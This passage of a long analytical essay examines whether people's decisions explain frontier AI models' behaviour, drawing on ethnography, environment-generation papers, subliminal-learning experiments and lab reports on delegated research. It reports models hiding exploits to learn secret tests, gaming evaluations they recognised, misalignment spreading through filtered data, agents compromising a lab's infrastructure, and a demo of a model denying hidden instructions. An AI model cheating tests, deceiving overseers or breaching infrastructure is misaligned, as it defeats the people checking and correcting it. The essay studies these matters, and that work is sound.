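It therefore seems better to count an unnoticed error as something people did and could have prevented, but not as a choice about the behavior. The goblins are a mixed case because people chose to reward a playful personality but did not notice for months the preference for creatures that came with it.

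An error can also matter less than it first appears. Redwood Research's writers believe Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, but doubt the accidents are the main cause. They suspect that Claude doesn't sharply distinguish its private reasoning from its answers, so ordinary training on the answers affects both.

### Do developers' decisions show in how often models cheat?

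If a developer's rewards, checks and mistakes strongly affect a model's behavior, models from different developers should differ in how readily they cheat. There is some sign that they do. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

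If such differences between developers proved large, they would contrast with the similarity among the models that all compared time to a river. All these developers pretrain on web text, so that alone could hardly explain a wide range, and decisions about post-training would be the likely explanation.

Several other things could contribute to the difference. Part of it may reflect ability, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less need to cheat, but a very weak model may fail to find the loophole. Some models may also recognize that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and picked the answer they inferred the testers wanted. Developers may also have trained on tasks that happen to resemble those in a particular test.

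A cheating rate also would not show which decisions mattered. A low rate could come from better verifiers, from separate training against cheating, or from a filter on the fine-tuning data. Models from one company can also differ widely, as Claude Mythos 5 and the two newer Claude models did in the simulated replication. Knowing which company trained a model, or what its staff believe about cheating, would therefore not be enough to predict how often the model cheats.

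## Does the finding hold when models make the design decisions?

An ethnographer could ask the people who chose CarCorp's cutoff of 500 why they hadn't chosen 550. Frontier labs now let models make a growing share of comparable decisions. Models write training tasks and the programs that score them, grade other models' answers, produce training text and write much of the code that runs the training. When a model makes such a decision, an ethnographer may have nobody to interview about it.

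### Generating environments automatically

Writing environments by hand is slow, and a small set gives a model little variety to learn from. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write hundreds. It uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every step that needs a language model.

Each environment is a short program that generates random puzzles at a chosen difficulty, writes them in English and checks the answers. One fills a grid with numbers, and the puzzle is to find the path with the smallest total from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The checker computes the smallest total itself and returns 1 if the answer matches.

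| Step | What the model or program does | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Claude proposes keywords after seeing one problem from each part of two reasoning benchmarks | The benchmarks, some extra keywords about algorithms, and which topics to drop because a rule can't check them |
| Tasks | Claude writes eight environments for each of about 100 keywords | The instructions and the structure of the code |
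| Review | Claude judges the environments and gets one chance to revise those that fail | The criteria, such as whether a question is unambiguous |
| Problems | The environments' own code generates them | How many to generate at each difficulty level |
| Difficulty | Claude attempts the problems, and a statistical test removes environments that don't get harder as the level rises | The test and its cutoff |

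About 800 environments were generated, and 418 were kept. None of the five steps requires a person to read a finished environment. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 16,000 of the resulting problems improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on a school math test.

Big-Bench Hard was also one of the two benchmarks that supplied the keywords. The keywords are only a word or two long, so they can't have leaked answers, but the model practised on the same topics that the test covers. The people who chose that benchmark probably influenced both what the model learned and how well it seemed to have learned it. An ethnographer on the project could have noticed the overlap and asked about it.

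He et al. could explain why "interval scheduling" was one of the keywords, but they would have no view about how an individual checker handles details such as back-to-back meetings. Suppose Claude had written a checker that treats a meeting ending at 3:00 and another starting at 3:00 as a clash. The trained model might then learn to leave gaps between meetings. The reviewer might not flag the problem either, since the same model wrote the checker.

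### Experts who decide which graders to trust

Rules can check a path through a grid but not whether a web page looks good. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to build and repair web pages. Models again did much of the work, but a panel of three to five senior designers decided which automatic measures could count toward the reward.

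The designers compared pairs of pages without knowing which system had made them. A measure, such as one for text contrast, then had to pass four tests:

1. It agreed with the designers on at least 85% of the pairs.
2. It fell when somebody damaged the relevant feature of a page and recovered after a repair, at least 90% of the time.
3. It preferred a page built to exploit it over a page the designers liked at most 20% of the time.
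4. It gave the same verdict at least 90% of the time when repeated.

Seven of the 16 measures computed from the rendered page passed, as did six of the ten qualities that model judges scored. Contrast and consistent spacing passed, but alignment and restrained use of color did not.

The reward for a finished page was

$$R = G \cdot \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k S_k - P\Big),$$

where $G$ is 0 if the page fails a basic check such as building without errors, each $S_k$ is a score, each $w_k$ is a weight that the researchers chose, and $P$ is a penalty for padding the page or taking extra turns. For building a page from a client's brief, working functions had a weight of 0.1. The computed measures, the judges' scores and a tournament among the model's eight attempts had 0.3 each. One page in the paper earned

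$$0.093 + 0.267 + 0.228 + 0.201 - 0.020 \approx 0.77.$$

The third and fourth terms, more than half of the credit, came from model judges.

An AI coding agent wrote the pages from which the repair tasks start. A model judge picked the best of several candidates, and a person spot-checked the selection. The agent also wrote part of the code that plants defects in those pages, and this code had to pass automatic checks. People set the weights and thresholds. During training, the system set an environment aside for human review if the judges' scores rose while scores from the designers or a withheld judge stayed flat.

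On new kinds of task, the designers preferred the trained model's pages to the untrained model's in 60% of comparisons. But pages for different briefs became slightly more alike, and their distinctiveness score fell from 0.47 to 0.454. Choubey and colleagues had built two measures to discourage generic pages. Both measure how unusual a page is rather than how good it is, so they couldn't pass the test of agreement with the designers. Model judges therefore supplied 80% of the reward for tasks that called for a distinctive style, and they favored what the paper calls their "central taste".

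The drop is small and may be noise. If the explanation is right, a sensible rule about which graders to trust removed the protection against sameness, even though no designer had voted for generic pages. People still chose that rule and gave a reason for it, and somebody could change it and train again. Keeping the designers preserved more of what ethnographers found at CarCorp than ReSyn's design does, at least for qualities designers agree on.

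### When reading the data doesn't help

Models also write training text, and a person who wants to know what a model will learn from it can usually start by reading some. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found an exception. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

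The same thing happened with misalignment. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining output still became misaligned.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose that the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and that a small training step $\Delta_T$ has given the teacher its trait. If $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One step of gradient descent toward those outputs, with squared error and a learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$. So

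$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Under this approximation, the student never moves against the direction the teacher moved, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, they have different $J$s and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, so it took the owl experiment to show that the effect persists under ordinary fine-tuning.

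The important decision was which model wrote the numbers. A reviewer could read every list, find nothing wrong and approve the dataset. OpenAI could trace its goblins through reused model outputs by searching for the word, but a trait that spreads in this way leaves no word to search for. A record of which model produced each dataset would at least identify a possible source, but it wouldn't reveal the trait unless somebody had already noticed it in the teacher.

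How often this happens in practice is unclear. Olmo 3 was trained on the outputs of models with different starting weights, so it was probably not affected in this way. The risk seems greater when a lab trains a model on text from a closely related model.

### How much of the research do models do?

ReSyn and the design project are small. Frontier labs have published their own estimates of how much they delegate.

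In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

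The rise is too steep to dismiss easily as an artifact of the method, but the exact figure depends on Claude's judgment of Claude. The figure also measures share of work, which may differ a lot from share of influence. For example, choosing what the next model should be good at may take only an afternoon but shape much of the work that follows.

OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an AI classifier examined the tasks researchers gave to coding agents, and that the success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company grouped tasks by how long a person would need. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13%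 to 35%. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and researchers presumably keep back some of the work they expect agents to do badly.

Both companies report that people still make the larger choices. OpenAI's staff set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR thinks models speed up research there mainly by assisting people.

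A similar division appears outside the labs' own research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

This supports Seaver less than it may seem to, because many of the decisions that ethnographers found most revealing were about how to do something. CarCorp's manager wanted better leads. The people working out how to predict them later chose the cutoff of 500, and Max deleted the leads around 500 after that. If a team today asked an agent for a model that predicts good leads, the agent might make both choices before anyone looked.

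Models are also getting better at choices that fall between planning and execution. Anthropic compared the next step Claude proposed with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Suppose a lab asks an agent to train a model to flatter people less, and the agent devises a training method that works. If people had decided how to measure flattery, their judgment would still determine what counted as an improvement. But to explain why the trained model flatters people less, a researcher would need to study a method that no person had designed.

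### Looking for a bigger loop

Seaver advises anyone who can't find a human in the loop to look for a bigger loop, and in these cases a bigger loop always includes one. He et al. decided to let Claude write the environments because hand-written tasks offered too little variety. Managers at Anthropic and OpenAI decided to let agents run experiments. People made these decisions to delegate, so the claim that humans are present in the loop still holds.

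However, the finding holds in a weaker form. The claim about "every stage" is true of ReSyn only if a stage is as broad as "task writing", for which people set the instructions and the criteria. It is false if writing each test counts as a stage, because Claude wrote the tests and nobody had to review them one by one.

Human reviewers can also see only a small fraction of what agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

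People can still step in. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This fits Seaver's remark that algorithms run only as long as people allow it. It also supports the correction claim for whole systems, but being able to pause training doesn't help anyone find a mistaken assumption in one of 418 puzzle checkers.

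The specificity claim carries over less well. At CarCorp, an observer could learn which definitions of a good lead people had rejected and why. With the scheduling checker, a researcher might still trace the model's tendency to leave gaps to one line of code and confirm this by retraining without that line. That would support half of the claim, but the other half concerns the views of whoever made the decision, and here no person made it.

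A bigger loop would include Anthropic, which trained the Claude model that wrote the checker. But Anthropic's staff weren't thinking about somebody else's puzzles when they trained the model, and their own choices were mostly distal. Each time the loop grows, it includes more people and explains less about how the checker handles back-to-back meetings. The decision to delegate is what biologists call permissive, because every checker depends on it but it doesn't explain why any of them works as it does.

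People often fail to consider alternatives too. For example, probably nobody decided that "I don't know" should get the same score as a wrong answer. But an omission leaves a question open, whereas Claude settled the question about meetings in a particular way.

One reply is that organizations have always delegated decisions. Executives don't know about most of what their managers and staff decide, but they remain answerable for it. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if no manager knew about it. MultiCo was answerable for the applicants it turned away, although a vendor had built the system that scored them. By the same reasoning, a lab that lets a model write its verifiers is responsible for what models learn from them.

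This is right about responsibility, and it is a good reason to reject "the model decided" as an excuse. But someone can be answerable for a decision without being able to explain it. When a manager delegated to Max, the chain of delegation ended with a person who knew what he had deleted and why, and an ethnographer could ask him. In ReSyn it ends with Claude. An ethnographer can ask Claude for its reasons too, but the reply would be newly generated text and might have little to do with what produced the code.

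Delegating design decisions to a model does have one advantage for research. Nobody could put Max back in the same week with different instructions and see whether he still deleted the leads. But a researcher who has kept the prompt and still has access to the same model can ask it for the scheduling environment a thousand times, count how often the checker treats back-to-back meetings as a clash, then change a sentence in the instructions and count again. This would show how much the checker depended on what people wrote.

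## What fieldwork exists in or near frontier labs?

To learn why people at a lab chose a reward or a dataset, a researcher has to be there, or at least talk to somebody who was.

In December 2026, five web searches and four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no sustained independent ethnography of pretraining or reinforcement learning inside a frontier lab. The searches didn't cover news archives or databases of theses and journal articles, so they could have missed one. Ethnographers have a long history of fieldwork in big technology companies, as Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) points out, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain why the searches found none.

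The program of a 2026 conference panel on methods for studying AI also suggests the gap is real. Aradau, Blanke and Pelizza convened it because they thought interviews, observation and document analysis were hard to use on work spread across many places. None of the 15 abstracts they accepted names a frontier lab. The sites include a Danish government taskforce, a computer science lab in Romania, a multinational financial company and an unnamed "AI laboratory". One abstract, on sexual material in training data, says that access to dataset curation and model training is usually restricted, and that to get inside information, researchers may have to ally with projects whose goals they don't share. A panel on methods probably attracts people who have had trouble with access, so it isn't a fair sample of the field, but long fieldwork at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have been an obvious fit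 for it.

The accounts that come closest to a training run are by the people who did the training. Independent fieldwork exists too, but further away.

### Developers' accounts of their own runs

The Marin project trains language models in public, from the first experiments onward, though its models are much smaller than frontier models. Its retrospective on an 8-billion-parameter model is unusually frank about how the developers made their decisions.

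They chose the size mostly because they had reserved enough computing capacity to train a model that big. They started before they knew the best recipe, and the run went through five unplanned phases. When they began to run out of text from their main source, they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and mixed in more carefully selected text to finish the model. Then they got more computing time, so they raised the rate again and trained on a different web corpus for another six trillion tokens. When time ran short, they finished the model a second time.

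The team based some data decisions on both evidence and hunches. In short trials, text from sources such as Wikipedia did not improve the model's task scores until the team also added FLAN, a collection of exercises. The team still left FLAN out when it first finished the model, because FLAN had done badly as the only addition and its repetitive templates looked suspicious. It left out some synthetic math text for similar reasons, and later called this a mistake. Adding the math text in a side run raised the score on a school math test from 50.9% to 61.1%, which is decent evidence for the dependence claim.

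For the last phase, the team repeated each high-quality source according to ratios it set "more or less arbitrarily". People chose these ratios, but an ethnographer who asked why one collection appeared five times would have learned nothing about anyone's values.

The retrospective also reports that after one change to the learning rate schedule, the model got better at predicting Wikipedia and scientific papers but worse at predicting posts from 4chan and tweets in African American English. This happened because some of the test texts ended with a space, the training texts didn't, and the new schedule had let the model learn the difference more thoroughly. An outsider could easily have mistaken the result for a bias toward educated prose, like the one Gururangan and colleagues found in a quality filter.

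No independent observer watched any of this, and the developers wrote the retrospective after the run, so it contains only what they remembered and were willing to admit. They admitted a lot, including that they had calculated an average of the model's weights the wrong way round.

Marin's team was also small. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept the team's later 32-billion-parameter training run going on most days, whereas large model releases typically have hundreds of authors. An ethnographer could have shadowed that one person.

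BigScience was a much larger attempt to train a model in the open. Over a year and a half, it produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte multilingual dataset, and used it to train BLOOM, one of the largest multilingual language models of its time. In *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues describe the work from the inside. The project grew from 10 working groups to 30, on subjects from data sourcing to law. Before acting on a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise. Participants made many of the technical decisions in written discussions on GitHub, so a researcher can still read some of the arguments.

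The participants also wanted their values to affect the model. They wrote an ethical charter and deliberately chose the dataset's languages instead of taking whatever the web supplied. The choice of languages probably fits the specificity claim well, because the reason for including a language and the effect on the model both concern that language. But deadlines also affected the project, because the supercomputer was available only for a limited time. Ideally, the participants would have decided how to govern the data, then found sources, then prepared the text. Instead, they did much of this work in parallel, with mixed success.

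Few projects let outsiders in so early. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. They found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and that wider participation comes after the release. By then, the decisions about pretraining have already been made.

### Interviews with people who handle the data

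Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked with data for language models. The interviews are old for this field, but they come closer than most fieldwork to a frontier lab's training data.

All ten participants agreed that data quality was the biggest challenge, but none could say exactly what data quality was. They all judged a dataset by looking at a handful of examples in a spreadsheet. They liked spreadsheets partly because they had to share data with directors and lawyers, who reviewed the safety-training datasets. One participant read the first ten examples "and then maybe some in the middle". If a flaw affects one example in a hundred, somebody who reads ten at random will miss it about 90% of the time, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

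The people who trained the models said they didn't look at the training data unless the model's outputs surprised them. One assumed the data team had already fixed everything. An engineer who worked on the data pipeline said "random teams" built parts of the data, and these parts were included even though "nobody really reviews it because you can't".

This presence is rather thin. People chose each part of the data, possibly without anyone deciding what the whole should contain. To learn the reasons for these choices, an ethnographer would have to find each of the random teams. The practice also limits correction, because developers who look at the data only when a behavior surprises them will not trace unsurprising behaviors back to it.

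The interviewers worked at Google too. This let them use internal organization charts to find the right people, but it means the study isn't independent. Each interview lasted half an hour, so the study draws on about five hours of conversation, and no one watched people read the spreadsheets.

Newer interview studies are mostly further from a frontier training run. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) draws on 16 practitioners, but most worked on self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports how people say they evaluate products that use language models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers what researchers expect to happen, not what they do at work.

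### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

The best recent example of fieldwork with a language model team took place at a private American university. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), Szymanski joined a three-person team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. The team was fine-tuning and testing InstructAI, a chatbot that advises university instructors on teaching.

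Szymanski observed the team for 70.8 hours, about a tenth of the time that Van den Broek and colleagues spent studying the hiring system at MultiCo. But Szymanski had access to daily meetings, Slack channels, email and shared documents. Szymanski wrote up the notes on the same day, under headings that included decision points, rationales and trade-offs.

The team wanted teaching consultants to supply example conversations for the chatbot to learn from. The consultants got tired of the repetitive work, and some were uneasy about having their knowledge built into training data. The team found workarounds for collecting conversations and added artificial examples through data augmentation. The consultants struggled to write criteria for a good answer because they knew little about AI, so they worked with the developers to write them. The team then scored the chatbot by combining the judgment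 of experts, developers and a language model.

Much of this could have happened at one of the supervised sites. People had to make the right answers before they could train on them, as Jaton's computer scientists did, and they alternated between using experts and doing without them, as MultiCo's vendor did. The study shows that the ethnographers' finding holds in the last stage of building a product on a language model. It can also provide evidence on half of the specificity claim, because the notes connect decisions with people's reasons. Testing the other half would require comparing versions of the chatbot trained with different decisions, which was not the study's purpose. Nobody on the team could explain decisions made during the model's pretraining.

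Companies have done similar work on their own products. Rheams (2024), a researcher at the software company Atlassian, helped developers and data scientists who began exploring an assistant for customer support in March 2023. Rheams planned to observe support engineers to learn where an assistant would fit into their day, so the fieldwork was more about the product's users than about training a model.

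### Chip engineers and the AI safety community

Joseph Wilson, an anthropologist, interned from 2023 to 2025 at NextChipAI, his name for a Toronto company that designs chips for running AI models. In *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025), he argues that technology companies present AI as working unaided even though people wrote the code, created the data, corrected the models and designed the chips.

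The fieldwork describes a box of 36 prototype chips arriving from Taiwan around midnight. About 30 employees gathered to see them, and four of the chips failed the electrical tests. Experienced engineers could find a fault by smelling a circuit board. One estimated that 30,000 or 40,000 people had helped make the chip, including those at outside suppliers.

Wilson uses the phrase to cover even more people than Ogle or Seaver did, which makes the presence claim even harder to deny and less informative. An engineer who lays out circuits affects how fast a model runs and how much energy it uses, but is unlikely to know why it flatters its users. Hardware can still influence a model indirectly, as when Marin's reserved capacity determined the size of its model. Wilson's statement that people created every piece of data was about 2023 models, and it doesn't fit Olmo 3, which learned from a great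 deal of text generated by other models.

One remark from the lab even counts against the specificity claim. When a junior engineer played down her part in getting the chip running, a colleague told her it was a team effort and nobody could point to a single person as the reason it worked. Wilson quotes this to show how much the engineers valued the group. If no single person can be credited with making a chip work, even though the engineers designed it circuit by circuit, the same is probably even more true of a model.

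Other researchers have studied the beliefs of people who work on AI. For *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come partly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Its members work throughout the technology industry. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls the study an ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues also noted how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation.

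This could help with the part of the specificity claim that concerns the makers' views. Those forums would probably help explain why a lab would add stories about well-behaved AI to its training data. But none of the four sites is a training team, and people who share a belief about the far future can still disagree about which documents to filter out. The same researchers had also begun to study the work of AI alignment specialists, according to Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, which could bring them closer to decisions about training.

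The journalist Jasmine Sun describes her reporting on San Francisco's AI scene as an "anthropology of disruption", according to Qureshi (2026). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sun said many people in the industry think the path of technology is already set. They expect that if they don't build a powerful system, a competitor will. This belief is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews, because people who feel they had no choice may not mention the decisions they made.

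### Journalists' visits and companies' studies of their staff

Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent months reporting on Anthropic for the New Yorker article "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either". He described the visits in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). Outsiders could go to only two floors, and friendly but firm public relations staff accompanied him. He found little to look at and compared the company's personality to a Swiss bank's.

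Employees did talk to him, and almost everyone seemed to think that the whole industry was moving too fast. They also gave demonstrations. In one, Josh Batson, a mathematician who studies what happens inside Claude, secretly instructed the model to keep bringing up bananas and to deny that it had been told to. Asked about quantum mechanics, Claude compared it to a banana and then claimed not to know why. Batson used an internal tool to look at the associations Claude was making. The demonstration used a finished model and was arranged for a visitor. An ethnographer would also want to attend routine meetings, since nobody knows in advance which one will produce a decision such as a cutoff of 500.

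The most useful detail for the specificity claim is about Claude's personality. Lewis-Kraus said that when Anthropic first released Claude in 2023, it turned out to have a slightly more intriguing personality than its competitors, and that the company then hired teams, including a philosopher, to cultivate it. If he has the order right, those later decisions may explain why Claude kept that personality and how it developed, but they can't explain where it came from. The existence of Batson's team also counts against the no-remainder claim, because Anthropic would hardly need people to investigate the inside of its model if a list of its own decisions explained the model's behavior.

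Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, visited Chinese labs as an outsider in 2026 and could presumably follow technical answers that a general reporter would miss. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, argues that leaders can shift resources between priorities, but that the evidence of whether something is working comes from the people training the models. A visitor who meets mainly executives would therefore miss much of that evidence.

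Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* is a much longer investigation of OpenAI. Books like this are good at explaining what a company was trying to achieve and who won its internal arguments. *What just happened?*, an essay on how alignment researchers helped to make AI more capable, cites Hao and Sebastian Mallaby as outsiders who could also see that this had happened. Their accounts are evidence about the direction of a company's research, but they provide little evidence about how a particular reward was designed.

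The labs have the best access to their own staff. Anthropic has studied how AI changes its engineers' work. Its estimate of Claude's share of research and OpenAI's success rates for coding agents both drew on internal records that no outsider could have searched. These studies bear on the presence claim because they indicate how many decisions people still make. But they are mainly about productivity, and a percentage does not explain why someone chose one dataset over another. The companies also decide what to publish. Crooked Timber warns that technology companies can use in-house social research to rubber-stamp their products, and that the researchers may have no say in what gets built.

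### Who has watched a decision about training?

| Site | Source of the account | Did the writers see training decisions being made? | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Developers, on their own run | Yes, they made them | Presence, dependence, correction |
| BigScience | Participants, on their own project | Yes, they took part | Presence, specificity |
| Google | Interviews by colleagues | No | Presence, correction |
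| University chatbot | Ethnographer on the team | Yes, for fine-tuning | Presence, specificity |
| Toronto chip company | Anthropologist working as an intern | No | Presence |
| AI safety community | Study of forums, forecasts, papers and prizes | No | Specificity |
| Anthropic | Journalist on supervised visits | No | Specificity, no remainder |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies' studies of their own staff | Mostly as totals | Presence |

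Only the university team had an ethnographer present when it made decisions about training data, and that team was adapting a model for one product. No outsider watched anyone design a reward for reinforcement learning at any of these sites. Barber and Denain's interviews cover reward design but rely on what people chose to tell them. The closest independent fieldwork to pretraining is probably still Engdahl's month in a computer vision lab, where researchers trained a model to predict the next token of a dance.

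An ethnographer who got into a frontier lab would also have to choose which team to observe. Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that semi-isolated teams build many frontier models. One team decides what kind of model to train and how, another runs the computing infrastructure, a third supplies the pretraining data, and a fourth does the post-training. An ethnographer who spent a year with the data team could explain in detail why it filtered out certain pages, but might never meet the person who decided to reward a playful personality during post-training.

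## What can be concluded when researchers cannot get in?

Companies with secrets sometimes admit ethnographers. DeepNetwork let Passi join its data science team, and the Toronto chip company took on Wilson as an intern. Frontier labs have stronger reasons to refuse, and most of these reasons apply more strongly to ethnographers than to other visitors.

### What keeps ethnographers out

The most obvious obstacle is trade secrecy. A competitor would like to know which reward worked, and probably also which ones the lab tried and abandoned. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An ethnographer would want that information and the arguments people had about it, and a competitor would find those arguments even harder to work out alone.

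A company can also let researchers in but restrict what they repeat. METR (2026) protects labs' secrets by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Ethnographers usually protect a company by changing its name, as they did with CarCorp, MultiCo and Whisper. This works because many companies sell leads or hire trainees. But only a handful train frontier models, so readers could identify one from a detail such as its chatbot's playful personality and frequent mentions of goblins.

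Outsiders who hold a lab's secrets may also attract thieves. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR had recently raised commitments of around $71 million and could afford to respond. An anthropologist who keeps two years of field notes on a university laptop would be an easier target.

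The fast pace of work is a problem mainly because busy people don't want to explain their work to a visitor. The delay before publication matters less. Jaton finished his fieldwork in December 2015 and published the article on saliency in 2017. On that schedule, a study of GPT-5.1 would come out after several newer models, but the way people argue about a reward probably changes more slowly than the models do.

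*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes academic partnerships with AI companies as highly constrained, typically with a requirement that the company approve what the researchers publish. A doctoral student could spend two years at a lab and end up without a thesis. This risk probably discourages researchers from asking for access, so the number of refusals would understate how much these constraints limit research.

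### What labs disclose and what they study

Researchers have tried to measure how much outsiders can learn without going in. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a scorecard, rates 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40, and that the leading labs increasingly withhold dataset sizes, parameter counts and computing costs.

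Some of that fall comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. A company that disclosed as much as before could have got a lower score. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, but the Index team had to prepare Anthropic's and five others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

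An ethnographer would still have most of the work to do even if a lab got a perfect score. The lab could publish the size of its dataset, the number of parameters and how much it spent on computing without giving a reason for any of them. Olmo 3 is far more open than that, but the reasons readers find in its documentation are still mostly the ones the team chose to write down.

Labs may also be disclosing more in private and less to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern private disclosure. Regulators may learn something useful from these disclosures, but social scientists cannot read them.

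What companies choose to research also affects what outsiders can learn. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six universities, and classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use.

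Strauss and colleagues see this as neglect of what happens after release. Alignment research is more relevant to how training decisions affect behavior, but a typical alignment paper presents a method and its results without explaining how the company decided what to reward in its next model. The count also excludes system cards, the long documents that labs publish with new models, which contain much of what outsiders know about training mistakes. It also ends before most of the relevant reinforcement learning research.

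Strauss and colleagues also note that only the companies have logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and methods, and the results of internal tests. The fine-tuning data would show the effect of some of the decisions, and the incident reports would describe some of the behaviors, so an outsider testing the specificity claim lacks good evidence about both the decisions and the behaviors.

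### Does missing fieldwork count for either side?

People on either side of this question can read too much into the lack of ethnographies of frontier developers. Someone who agrees with Seaver might say that frontier models look mysterious only because nobody has watched the people who build them. Someone who thinks developers grow their models might answer that nobody has ever found the people who decided on the models' odd behaviors.

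Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the ethnographers' finding carries over, and $N$ the fact that nobody has done the fieldwork. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(\text{not } H \mid N)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(N \mid H)}{P(N \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is how much the absence of ethnographies changes the odds. It is about 1, because trade secrets, security and busy staff would keep ethnographers out whether or not anyone could match behaviors to decisions. The odds therefore stay about the same.

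The likelihood ratio may not be exactly 1. If a lab could trace every embarrassing model behavior to a named person's decision, its lawyers would have an extra reason to keep observers away. If it could trace hardly any, its managers might not want outsiders to find that out. These motives shift the ratio in opposite directions, and nobody knows how strong either is, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the difference between them.

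Researchers who can't get into OpenAI can still get evidence about dependence from experiments on open models. Fieldwork would mostly add information about people's reasons and about decisions that no paper reported.

### How selective publication can distort the record

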